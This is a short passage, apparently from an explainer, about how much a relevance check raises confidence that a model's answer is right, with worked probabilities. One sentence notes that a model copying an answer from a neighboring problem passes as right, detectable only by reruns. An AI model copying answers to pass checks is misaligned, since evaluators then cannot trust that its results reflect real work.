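Right answers are equally likely to pass either test, so the relevance check is more useful only because fewer wrong answers pass it. An answer that fails the relevance check has a 14% chance of being right.

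These figures measure only whether the answer is right. An 8 copied from the neighbor counts as right, so only the reruns can show that the model copied it.

The value of the check also depends on how accurate the model is. If a model is right 95% of the time and the other rates stay the same, passing the relevance check raises confidence in an answer only from 95% to 99%. An answer that fails would still be right about 54% of the time, so it is worth rerunning the problem before rejecting the answer.
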